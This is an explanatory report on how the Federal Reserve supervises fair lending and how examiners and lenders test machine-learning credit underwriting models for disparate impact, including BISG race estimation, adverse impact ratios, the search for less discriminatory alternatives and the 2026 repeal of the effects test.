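# Federal Reserve fair lending supervision and algorithmic credit underwriting

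## The lending laws, the agencies and a Federal Reserve fair lending examination

U.S. fair lending law forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age when they decide who gets credit and on what terms. The Federal Reserve System (the Fed), the country's central bank, checks that state member banks obey it. These are state-chartered banks that have joined the System, and the Fed is their main federal supervisor. The Fed's Board of Governors (the Board) sets supervisory policy, and examiners from the twelve regional Reserve Banks carry it out.

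Underwriting, the decision whether to make a loan, used to rest mostly on a loan officer's judgment. Many lenders now use statistical models for much of it. Some use machine-learning credit models, which learn from past loans how to predict default and usually combine many interacting inputs. The law applies to a model's decisions as it does to a loan officer's, but the examination manual dates from 2009 and was written with simpler scoring systems in mind.

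### What the two laws prohibit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers every kind of credit, including loans to businesses. It bars discrimination because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, because an applicant receives public assistance, or because an applicant has in good faith used rights under federal consumer credit law. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including making and buying home loans. It omits marital status, age and public assistance but adds disability and familial status, which mainly means having children under 18. Mortgage lenders must comply with both laws. Lawyers call each of the grounds these laws protect a prohibited basis. Regulation B contains the detailed rules under ECOA, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has written it for most creditors since 2011.

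Lenders can break these laws in three ways. Fed examiners learn to recognize all three from the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), which the Board issued with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the National Credit Union Administration, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

Overt discrimination is the most obvious form. In the agencies' example, a lender offered a credit card with a limit of up to $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30 and up to $1,500 to older applicants. A lender can also violate the law by expressing a discriminatory preference it never acts on, as when a loan officer tells a customer that the bank dislikes lending to Native Americans but has to comply with the law.

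Other disparate treatment becomes apparent only when someone compares applicants. For example, a lender finds a court judgment in a non-minority couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that the court had vacated it, and makes the car loan. The lender then refuses a minority couple with a similar report without discussing it with them. Showing disparate treatment here doesn't require proof of prejudice beyond the difference in treatment itself.

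Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a neutral rule equally to all applicants, but the rule harms a protected group more than others. The agencies give the example of a bank that refuses to make loans below $60,000 on single-family houses. The minimum excludes a disproportionate number of minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live.

A disparity of this kind does not yet amount to a violation. The legal test, which Regulation B used to call the effects test, has three steps:

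1. Does the policy disproportionately exclude or burden people on a prohibited basis?
2. If so, does a business necessity justify it? The justification has to be "manifest" and not hypothetical or speculative, though cost and profitability can count.
3. If it does, could another policy serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect? Such a policy is a less discriminatory alternative, and its existence can turn a justified policy into a violation.

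The bank with the $60,000 minimum might show that it loses money on small loans because they cost almost as much to process as large ones. An examiner could then ask whether a lower minimum and a modest fee would cover the cost and exclude fewer people. The bank's intent does not matter at any step of the test. The CFPB removed this test from Regulation B in July 2026, so the 2009 description no longer matches the rule that most lenders follow under ECOA.

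### Who supervises whom

Before 2011, the Fed supervised state member banks under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the CFPB and divided this work by bank size. *Fair Lending Webinar*, published in the Fed's journal Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that the division took effect on July 21, 2011. The Fed enforces both laws at state member banks with assets of $10 billion or less. The CFPB enforces ECOA at larger banks and, generally, at the smaller banks affiliated with them. *Consumer and Community Affairs*, a chapter of the Fed's annual report for 2024, and *Consumer Compliance*, the Fed's current overview, both confirm that the Fed retains its Fair Housing Act role at state member banks of every size.

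The split applies even to mortgages, which fall under both laws. *The Federal Reserve System's Top-Issued Fair Lending Matters Requiring Immediate Attention* (Sonbuchner, 2024), by a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, traces it to Dodd-Frank's definition of the laws the CFPB enforces, which leaves out the Fair Housing Act.

The Fed can review models for cards, car loans or small-business credit under fair lending law only at banks below the asset line. Suppose a state member bank with $50 billion in assets uses one machine-learning model for credit cards and another for mortgages. The CFPB examines the card model under ECOA, and the Fed has no fair lending authority over it. Both agencies can review the mortgage model, each under its own statute.

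State member banks are also a minority of American banks. *How Fed handles fair lending referrals*, an undated Banking Exchange article from after Dodd-Frank, puts their number at over 800. The FDIC supervises about 2,755 state-chartered banks and thrifts outside the Federal Reserve System, according to its *Consumer Compliance Supervisory Highlights* (2026), and the OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve reported that the Reserve Banks completed 204 consumer compliance examinations of state member banks in 2024.

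### How an examination runs

Examiners evaluate fair lending risk at each of those consumer compliance examinations, and as of December 2024 they still used the 2009 risk factors to decide where to look, according to Sonbuchner. The underwriting factors include large gaps in denial rates, vague lending criteria and frequent exceptions to policy. A typical warning sign in pricing is a loan officer who earns more by charging borrowers more. Other factors cover marketing, steering (nudging some applicants toward worse products) and redlining (withholding credit or offering it on worse terms because of who lives in a neighborhood). Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed's 2025 Interagency Webinar* reports that staff at the Fed's December 2025 webinar for lenders named redlining, pricing disparities and weak compliance systems as continuing concerns.

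The examiner uses these signs to pick one or more "focal points". A focal point combines a loan product, a market, a decision center, a period, a prohibited basis and a comparison group. An examiner might, for instance, compare Hispanic and non-Hispanic white applicants for home-purchase loans at one underwriting center last year. A focal point gets higher priority if the risk factors are severe, the data are good, loan volume is high or the compliance program is weak. Examiners must at least consider mortgages at any bank that makes them. Federal law requires many mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex, but lenders generally lack such records for other consumer loans, so an examiner may have to infer ethnicity from a surname or sex from a given name.

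Examiners next review the bank's own compliance program, and they use smaller samples if it is strong. The bank must share any "self-evaluation", meaning an analysis of its existing loan files for discrimination. It may withhold the results of a "self-test", which generates new data, such as by sending people to pose as applicants.

The classic method of proof is to compare loan files. The examiner samples protected-group applicants whom the bank refused and comparison-group applicants whom it approved. If there are 5 to 50 refusals, the examiner reads them all; if there are more than 150, the examiner reads between 75 and 150. Clearly qualified and clearly unqualified applicants reveal little, so the examiner concentrates on marginal cases, where a loan officer could choose whether to help. For each reason for denial, the examiner uses the refused applicant who came closest to qualifying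 as the benchmark. Any approved applicant who appears no better qualified than the benchmark is an "overlap", which the bank has to explain.

The examiner must also adjust for any favorable treatment before comparing applicants. Suppose the bank counted an approved applicant's overtime pay, which lowered that applicant's debt payments to 42 percent of income, but ignored a refused applicant's overtime and arrived at 46 percent. With overtime included, the refused applicant's figure would have been 41 percent. The examiner uses that figure, which makes the refused applicant the stronger of the two on this measure.

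Where a bank makes many mortgages or uses credit scoring, an agency's policy may call for regression instead. Regression estimates how factors such as income and debt relate to the outcome, and then whether one group fared worse than others with the same factors. The 2009 procedures leave the details to each agency. When the Board adopted them in *Revised FFIEC Fair Lending Examination Procedures and Use of Specialized Examination Techniques* (2009), it told Reserve Banks that Board staff could supply supplemental analyses.

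Examiners then ask management to explain each apparent problem. They document every explanation, including those the bank later abandons, and test them against other files. They may not supply a reason for the bank. A poor credit history, for example, excuses a denial only if the bank relied on it at the time. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009) calls for skepticism about a "gut feeling" about an applicant unless the bank can point to a specific fact behind it.

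If the explanations fail, the examiner writes up the violations and consults agency staff about enforcement. Milder outcomes are common, such as a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" for more serious problems, which the bank then has to correct. Sonbuchner listed the four leading fair lending matters of 2022: no risk assessment, no training, poor monitoring of loan officers' exceptions, and failure to adjust untaxed income. Without that adjustment, an applicant with $3,000 a month in untaxed disability income and $1,500 in debt payments has a debt ratio of 50 percent and fails a 40 percent limit. At a 25 percent tax rate, that income is worth $4,000 before tax, which lowers the ratio to 37.5 percent. An automated system could make the same mistake thousands of times, but none of the four matters concerned a credit model as such.

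Under ECOA, the Board must refer a matter to the Justice Department if it has reason to believe that a lender engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination. The Justice Department can then investigate the matter or return it. In guidance from 1996, the Department of Justice (2005) told the bank regulators that one characteristic of the matters it would probably return was that the practice had stopped.

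The Federal Reserve reported that the Board referred no fair lending matters in 2024. The CFPB referred four, according to Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026). The absence of Fed referrals could mean that banks lent lawfully, that examiners missed violations, or that they found only isolated ones that the Fed could settle privately with the bank. Public complaints give little help in choosing between these explanations, because the Fed received only ten alleging credit discrimination that year.

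### Where a credit model enters

The examiner learns about a model early, by asking what systems the bank uses. The appendix has a long list of information to request about scoring models. It covers who built each model and on what population, what the bank uses it for, every variable and its possible values, the cutoff scores, any revalidation or disparate impact analysis, and how the bank chooses the reasons it gives rejected applicants. A scoring variable that is itself a prohibited basis is a risk factor for overt discrimination, with special rules for age.

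Such a list suits a scorecard with a dozen variables. It works less well for the auto lenders' models that CFPB examiners encountered, some of which had more than a thousand inputs, according to JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*. Someone reading through the variables would see one labeled "sex" but is unlikely to notice that several innocuous ones together act as a proxy for it.

The usual comparison of files has a different weakness. For scored loans, the agencies direct examiners mainly to overrides, where staff approved someone below the cutoff or refused someone above it. This focus makes sense because overrides bring back human discretion, but a fully automated lender may have none. Regression can fail for a related reason. If a score alone decides every application, applicants with the same score always get the same answer, so an analysis that controls for the score will find no gap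 between groups. Any remaining discrimination lies in the model's inputs and design, or in its effects.

The 2009 text contains very little about disparate impact that is specific to models. The appendix section headed "Disparate Impact and Credit Scoring Algorithms" is a single sentence instructing examiners to consult agency staff about "potential disparate *treatment* issues" (emphasis added), which does not match the heading. The agencies also stated that the procedures "do not call for examiners to plan examinations" around disparate impact, so examiners deal with it if they come across it.

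An examiner who comes across possible disparate impact turns to a general checklist in the appendix. The examiner must identify a specific policy or criterion that is neutral on its face but falls disproportionately on a protected group, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Changing the policy must clearly reduce the disparity. The policy must also lack a clear rationale, or there must appear to be an alternative that would work about as well. If all these conditions are met, the examiner consults colleagues about asking the bank to justify the policy and describe the alternatives it considered.

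Whether a machine-learning model fits the checklist depends on what counts as the "specific policy". If the whole model counts, examiners can review the bank's choice of that model over another, and a search for alternatives makes sense. If examiners must isolate a single input, a model with a thousand interacting inputs may escape scrutiny, since removing any one of them could change almost nothing. The agencies did not settle this in 2009. CFPB examiners later took the broader view in practice. The CFPB's fair lending report for 2023 (CFPB, 2024) described assessing whether institutions had searched for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. The Fed's list of consumer affairs letters for 2024 and 2025 shows no comparable account. None of the titles mentions credit models or disparate impact, though the list omits letters containing confidential supervisory information (Consumer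 Compliance Outlook, 2026).

Examiners also review models that a bank buys from a vendor. Their request list includes the vendor's name and, where a bank uses an outside credit score as one criterion among others, the vendor's advice and the bank's own basis for relying on the score. The agencies also warned that a bank may be liable if it takes part in transactions where it knew, or reasonably should have known, that another party was discriminating. They were writing about brokers and contractors, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a company that supplies the credit decision itself. In practice, a vendor may withhold its variables and training data as trade secrets.

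### The 2026 model risk guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their separate 2011 guidance on banks' models with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models" and does not mention fair lending, ECOA or the Fair Housing Act.

The difference in purpose leads to different tests. Under the guidance, a bank validates a model by examining its design, comparing its predictions with outcomes, and monitoring it for deterioration. If a model predicts a 5 percent default rate and 5 percent of borrowers default, it does well on the comparison with outcomes. It could still approve 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of another. The validation would not require the bank to check for that difference, which is where a fair lending review starts.

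The same evidence can be used in both exercises. A bank that follows the guidance will have an inventory of its models, records of how it built them, and comparisons with other models, which are all useful for finding a less discriminatory alternative. The agencies also expect banks to understand and monitor vendor models, even when the vendor withholds code or data. In September 2026, they proposed new guidance on third-party risk in general.

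But the guidance gives an examiner little leverage. The agencies wrote that they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on violations of law, which would include violations of the lending laws. The guidance covers conventional machine-learning credit models but not generative or agentic AI. The agencies expect it to matter most to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in assets. The state member banks that the Fed examines under ECOA have $10 billion or less, so it will probably matter less to them unless their models are unusually numerous or complex.

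## Testing a machine-learning credit model for disparate impact

ECOA does not say how large a gap between groups in a credit model's decisions has to be to matter, or how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow it. An analyst applying the three-step test has to judge both, and first has to know or guess which group each applicant belongs to.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

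Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, so an examiner reviewing a card or car-loan model must estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the version that CFPB examiners adopted.

The method starts with a Census Bureau list of surnames, which gives the share of people with each name who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. On that list, 73 percent of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white. The analyst then adjusts the figure for the applicant's neighborhood, using Bayes' theorem:

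$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

Here *r* is a group, *s* a surname and *g* a neighborhood. P(*r* | *s*) comes from the surname list, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's adults nationwide who live in the neighborhood. For simplicity, suppose that every Smith who isn't white is Black, and that the share of the country's Black adults who live in the applicant's neighborhood is five times the share of its white adults who do. The weights are 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 for white and 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 for Black. The probability that this applicant is Black is then 1.35 / (0.73 + 1.35), or 65 percent, compared with 27 percent from the surname alone.

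The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It also works only for surnames on the list. About 10 percent of the population have surnames too rare to be included, and the CFPB dropped such applicants from its analysis. Many of the missing names belong to minority groups, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

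A larger error can arise when the analyst turns probabilities into approval rates. One common approach counts the applicant above as 0.65 of a Black applicant and 0.35 of a white one. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 50 percent probability of being Black, and the lender approves 30 of the 50 who are white and 20 of the 50 who are Black. Weighting assigns half of the 50 approvals to each group, so both appear to have an approval rate of 50 percent, when the true rates are 60 percent for white applicants and 40 percent for Black applicants. Real cases are less extreme, but BISG generally makes disparities look smaller than they are, according to McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. An analyst can instead assign people to a group only when their probability passes a cutoff. This can overstate or understate the disparity, depending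 on the cutoff, according to Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*.

BISG's errors are especially large for Black borrowers because Black and white Americans share many surnames. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) checked BISG against the race that small-business owners reported when they took government-guaranteed loans during the pandemic. The correlation for being Black was only 0.52, and BISG made more than two errors for every Black borrower it identified correctly. Among applicants to Lendio, an online loan marketplace, the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points under BISG but 2.3 points when the researchers inferred race from photographs, a method that had matched self-reported race much better.

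Fisher and colleagues, all affiliated with the software vendor Stratyfy, offer a better estimator, which regresses approvals on the race probabilities. It fits a line to how approval rates change as the probability of being Black rises, then extends that line to 0 and 100 percent. This works if names and addresses are related to approval only through race. Addresses often don't meet that condition, because living in a poor neighborhood can lower white applicants' approval rates too. Fisher and colleagues therefore also offer a version that uses surnames alone. On Los Angeles mortgage data from 2023, their approach cut the typical error in a Black–white ratio of approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2.

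The Fed has not always used BISG. In its 2014 paper, the CFPB noted that the Fed used a Census list of Spanish surnames to identify Hispanic borrowers in car loans arranged by dealers. Such a list does not help identify Black borrowers.

### Measuring the gap

After applicants' race is known or estimated, the analyst usually computes an adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. For example, a hypothetical bank uses Model A and has tested a possible replacement, Model B, on the same applicants.

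| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 60% | 58% |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 47% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.757 |

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

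Model A falls below the four-fifths benchmark and Model B, at 0.81, is just above it, but the benchmark comes from employment law, where federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring tests. It is not a safe harbor in lending, and it would make a poor one because a ratio of approval rates can hide a large gap in denial rates. A lender that approves 98 percent of white applicants and 90 percent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.92, yet it denies Black applicants at five times the rate.

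Lenders use several measures and choose their own thresholds. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about this testing for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Some interviewees described adverse impact ratios, and others described standardized differences between groups' average scores. They generally considered whether a gap was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. One engineer said that no regulator had prescribed a method, "so as long as it's reasonable" a lender could use its own.

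### Whether credit risk explains the gap

A low ratio may reflect real differences in default risk, which is the usual business justification for a credit model. One lender in the interview study compared each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considered the model low-risk if the two were similar. That comparison helps justify the gap, but it doesn't complete the last step of the test because it can't rule out another model that would predict default equally well with a smaller gap.

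A model can also be accurate overall but much less accurate for one group. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that the fit of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. A lender that checks only the overall AUC would miss this difference.

Another test compares lenders' profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn roughly the same return, and an unusually high return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a U.S. fintech platform made in 2019, estimating race with BISG and sex from first names. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian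 borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore paid somewhat too little, and women paid too much.

Coots and colleagues traced the lower returns on loans to Black and male borrowers at least partly to miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates did not match actual ones. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on its inputs, without race or sex. Their model underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women. Caution about risk does not explain the lower returns, because the lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans and its targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest. Differences in how people shop for loans did not explain them either.

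The adverse impact ratio is not enough on its own, because a lender could approve a lower share of Black applicants, and so have a poor ratio, while undercharging the Black borrowers it accepts. But the audit covered only one lender's pricing. If a lender refused Black applicants at random and then priced the remaining loans fairly, the profit test would not detect the discrimination.

More accurate credit models can widen gaps between racial and ethnic groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on U.S. mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In the paper's simulated credit market, differences in interest rates between groups grew, mainly because the machine-learning models were more flexible rather than because they inferred borrowers' race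 or ethnicity. Screening the inputs for proxies would therefore not have removed most of that increase.

### Is Model B a less discriminatory alternative?

Model B would approve 50 more of every 1,000 Black applicants and 20 fewer of every 1,000 white applicants, but it would wrongly rank about three more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. Whether it counts as a less discriminatory alternative depends on how much accuracy the law requires the bank to give up for fairness, and the law is vague about that. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), courts do not seem to expect lenders to bear significant costs, but they do not let lenders reject an alternative just because it has some cost.

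Lenders set their own tolerances for lost performance. Black and colleagues heard of firms that accept a loss of 1 to 2 percent. Model B loses about 0.4 percent of Model A's AUC, so it would be within that tolerance. Other firms accept no loss, and one interviewee had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

That last position is hard to defend. In the fintech audit, the 95 percent confidence interval for a model's AUC ran from 0.662 to 0.669, even with tens of thousands of loans. A difference of 0.003 is within that margin of error, though a bank could measure it more precisely by comparing both models on the same borrowers. An interviewee also pointed out that lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it. A bank that tolerates such losses in ordinary use can't easily argue that avoiding a much smaller one is a business necessity.

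The bank has a stronger argument: AUC covers every possible cutoff, but the bank lends at only one, and a model with a slightly lower AUC could make costly mistakes among applicants near it. The bank should therefore compare expected losses on the loans each model would approve. Unless Model B's losses are substantially higher, there is a strong case for treating it as a less discriminatory alternative. Even then, a Model C might improve on Model B's ratio of 0.81.

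### How lenders search, and when they can stop

Most of the lenders in the interview study search for less discriminatory models using "drop-one" analysis. They remove one input, retrain the model, check accuracy and disparity, and repeat for each input. The method is easy to explain to an examiner, but it achieves little in a model with a thousand interacting inputs. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works.

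Other methods change the training itself. With reweighting, the developer makes some past loans count for more, for example those to members of a protected group who repaid. With a fairness penalty, the developer trains the model to minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{disparity}$$

where λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a smaller gap. At zero the result is an ordinary model, and raising λ produces a series of candidates that the bank can compare.

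A developer can also train many models and keep the least discriminatory one that is accurate enough. Training is partly random, for example in which loans end up in the training sample, so repeating it produces models of similar accuracy that approve different people. A few interviewees described building thousands of candidate models this way, with varying designs. One of the industry's main complaints is that such a search has no natural stopping point.

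Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. The bank decides how much a reduction in disparity is worth and what another model costs to train, then stops when the expected improvement no longer justifies the cost. The difficulty is that it doesn't know what the next model will look like. They prove a limit on the chance that model *t* + 1 will beat the best of the first *t*:

$$\bar{p}_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

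This holds simultaneously for every *t* above 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bank can check after each model and stop at any point. Multiplying the limit by the remaining gap gives a ceiling on the expected improvement, since a model can at most close the gap. Model B's gap is 11 percentage points. If it were the best of 61 models and δ were 0.05, the limit would be about 11 percent and the ceiling about 1.2 points. After 1,001 models, the ceiling would be about 0.1 points. The bank could show an examiner this calculation as evidence that it had searched enough, provided that errors in measuring disparity satisfy the proof's assumptions.

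The ceiling is cautious. Gains ran out sooner in the experiments, where each model after about the first 60 reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The models' highest and lowest disparities often differed by about 20 percent, but their accuracy usually differed by less than 5 percent, so a large reduction in disparity tended to require little loss of accuracy.

Only one of their three datasets concerns lending, though, and it contains the main exception. With random forests (models that average many decision trees) trained on 2017 New York mortgage applications, choosing the least discriminatory model could reduce accuracy by about 5 percent. They also used samples of just 3,000 records. A bank with a million loans would probably see less variation between models, and so gain less from retraining alone.

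### The disparate treatment objection

Many lenders doubt that they may legally search for models this way. If the bank switches from Model A to Model B because Model B approves more Black applicants, it will deny some white applicants whom Model A would have approved. These lenders reason that because race is the reason for the switch, the bank would be engaging in disparate treatment to reduce disparate impact.

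One reply is that Model B doesn't take race as an input, so two applicants with identical files get the same decision. By contrast, the model that Coots and colleagues built to correct the fintech platform's miscalibration took race and sex as inputs. Lenders can't lawfully use such a model, and it would have lowered approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points. Choosing a model with a smaller racial gap is different from adding race to a model, and here the two would have had opposite effects on approvals of Black applicants.

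Another reply is that looking for a less discriminatory alternative always means looking at results by group, with or without an algorithm. A bank does this when it lowers its minimum loan size after learning whom the minimum excludes. This reply is persuasive to someone who accepts the disparate impact test, but a critic who thinks the test itself requires unlawful attention to race will object in both cases. They disagree about whether disparate treatment concerns only how a lender decides each application or also why it chooses a policy.

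Some lenders use race only to compare finished models. An engineer told Black and colleagues that the firm's lawyers were comfortable with "that level of arm's length". A fairness penalty is harder to defend on those grounds because it uses information about race to shape the model during training. Black and colleagues think the industry reads the law too strictly, but they leave the legal argument to other work.

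Out of caution, many lenders keep model developers away from racial data, and some also withhold the test results, which makes the search for less discriminatory models worse. One engineer described developers being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives developers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because it fears they could reconstruct the demographic data from repeated results.

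Interviewees said that examinations, more than lawsuits, made their firms do this work. But Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller institutions, so their findings may not describe the banks that the Fed examines under ECOA.

### What the CFPB asked for and what the Fed has published

The most detailed public account of examiners testing machine-learning credit models is a special edition of the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025). Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white applicants at credit card lenders, and that some of the lenders' models contributed to the gaps. They then used open-source debiasing tools to build alternative models, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully with comparable accuracy.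 The CFPB did not publish how much disparities or accuracy changed, so outsiders can't judge what it meant by "comparable".

The examiners told the card lenders to test their models for disparities, write down the specific business need that each model served, and set standards for judging whether it met that need. Where a model produced disparities, the lender had to use methods suited to the model's complexity to search for alternatives, and record why it chose its model. The CFPB also found car lenders that kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without measuring how much it added. It told them to review each input before using it, checking how it related to creditworthiness and whether it might act as a proxy.

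The CFPB has since abandoned this approach. Before it removed disparate impact from Regulation B, it said in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments based only on statistical evidence. Black and colleagues describe this decision as essentially ending the CFPB's review of disparate impact. The 2025 document is still a useful description of how an examiner can test a model, but it no longer reflects what the CFPB expects.

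The Fed's nearest counterpart is a July 2023 speech, *Furthering the Vision of the Fair Housing Act*, by Michael Barr, then the Board's Vice Chair for Supervision. Barr told the National Fair Housing Alliance that "the disparate impact test is an important tool" (Barr 2023), though the views were his own, according to a footnote. Barr warned that machine learning could amplify bias in its training data, and that inputs might correlate with a protected group without having enough to do with creditworthiness. He added that opaque models make these risks worse.

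Barr said that a specialized team of lawyers, economists and analysts helps with the Fed's fair lending reviews, and that examiners check whether banks have proper controls over new technologies. He did not mention searching for less discriminatory alternatives or explain how to measure a disparity. The speech cited a 2021 Fed presentation on alternative data and machine learning, which dealt with marketing, not underwriting. Its example of guidance on controls was the 2011 model risk guidance, which the agencies replaced in 2026. For a state member bank choosing between Model A and Model B, the speech gave no figure for an acceptable disparity or for how much accuracy to give up to reduce one.

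## The 2026 repeal of the effects test and the Federal Reserve's position

The Board wrote the effects test that the CFPB removed from Regulation B in July 2026. Congress passed ECOA in 1974 and re-enacted and expanded it in 1976. The Board, which then wrote all the rules under ECOA, added the test in January 1977. The statute does not mention an effects test, so the Board relied on the committee reports behind the 1976 law. The Senate committee had written that "agencies are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and it named *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) as a guide. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court held that an employer broke federal employment law by using neutral job requirements that excluded Black workers and had no proven connection to the work.

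The official commentary on Regulation B later applied the test to credit scoring, warning that lenders could face challenges over neutral factors in a scoring system. In 1994, the Board joined the Justice Department and other agencies in stating that ECOA covers disparate impact. The CFPB copied the Board's rule with few changes when it took over rulemaking in 2011.

### How the other agencies dropped the test

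In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate impact liability (National Law Review). The OCC removed disparate impact from its examinations on July 14, 2025, and the FDIC did the same on August 29, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The FDIC said it would now assess discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment" (OBA, *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual*, 2025). The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) also moved away from disparate impact in 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed in August 2026 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

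The CFPB went further because it could change the rule itself. It proposed the repeal in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to it, and adopted the proposal unchanged. It published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21. The new section 1002.6(a) states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in deciding whether a lender has discriminated. The CFPB also deleted the warning about credit scoring.

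In its July 2026 examination procedures, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), the CFPB continues to use the 2009 interagency procedures "temporarily" but tells examiners to disregard the parts on disparate impact. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a separate CFPB review that helps examiners decide where to look still includes a module on models. Examiners can therefore still ask how a card lender built its model, but they would be looking for disparate treatment.

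### Intentional proxies

Under the new commentary, a lender still violates ECOA if it uses a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic and designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. For example, a lender breaks the rule if it adds ZIP codes to a model to keep out Hispanic applicants, but not if the model uses ZIP codes only because they predict default and refuses more Hispanic applicants as a result.

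A lender that discovers the effect and keeps the ZIP codes anyway falls between these cases. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has distinguished acting because of an effect on a group from acting in spite of it. If courts read the commentary the same way, this lender is probably safe as long as it kept the input for its predictive value. An examiner would need evidence of purpose, such as an email or an input that adds no accuracy. Such evidence is scarce with machine-learning models because a proxy can emerge from training without anyone choosing it.

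### The dispute over ECOA's text

The CFPB's argument has four main premises:

1. An antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the effects of an action, and not if it refers only to discrimination.
2. ECOA's text does not refer to effects.
3. Committee reports cannot supply what the text lacks.
4. Leaving out disparate impact is consistent with ECOA's purpose.

The CFPB bases its demand for language about effects on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court wrote that courts must read antidiscrimination laws this way "when their text refers to the consequences of actions" and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Taken literally, this means that such language is sufficient, not that it is necessary, and some commenters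 objected that the Court's precedents leave room for laws with other wording.

The Fair Housing Act's lending section complicates the CFPB's argument. The Act's section on sales and rentals forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race, which the Court read as a reference to consequences. The lending section has no such phrase and only forbids lenders to "discriminate" in making loans available or setting their terms, yet the Court treated both sections as covering disparate impact. The CFPB answers that effects language in one provision can make a closely connected provision ambiguous, and that ECOA has no effects language anywhere. This distinction is coherent, but in drawing it the CFPB concedes that "discriminate" can include disparate impact in some contexts.

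Opponents also argue that ECOA's wording can support an effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*. But the phrase was the Court's own. The employment statute it was interpreting said "because of" and also referred to practices that "adversely affect" workers. *Griggs* therefore shows what "discriminate on the basis of" could mean to a lawyer in 1971, three years before ECOA, but not that the two statutes have the same wording.

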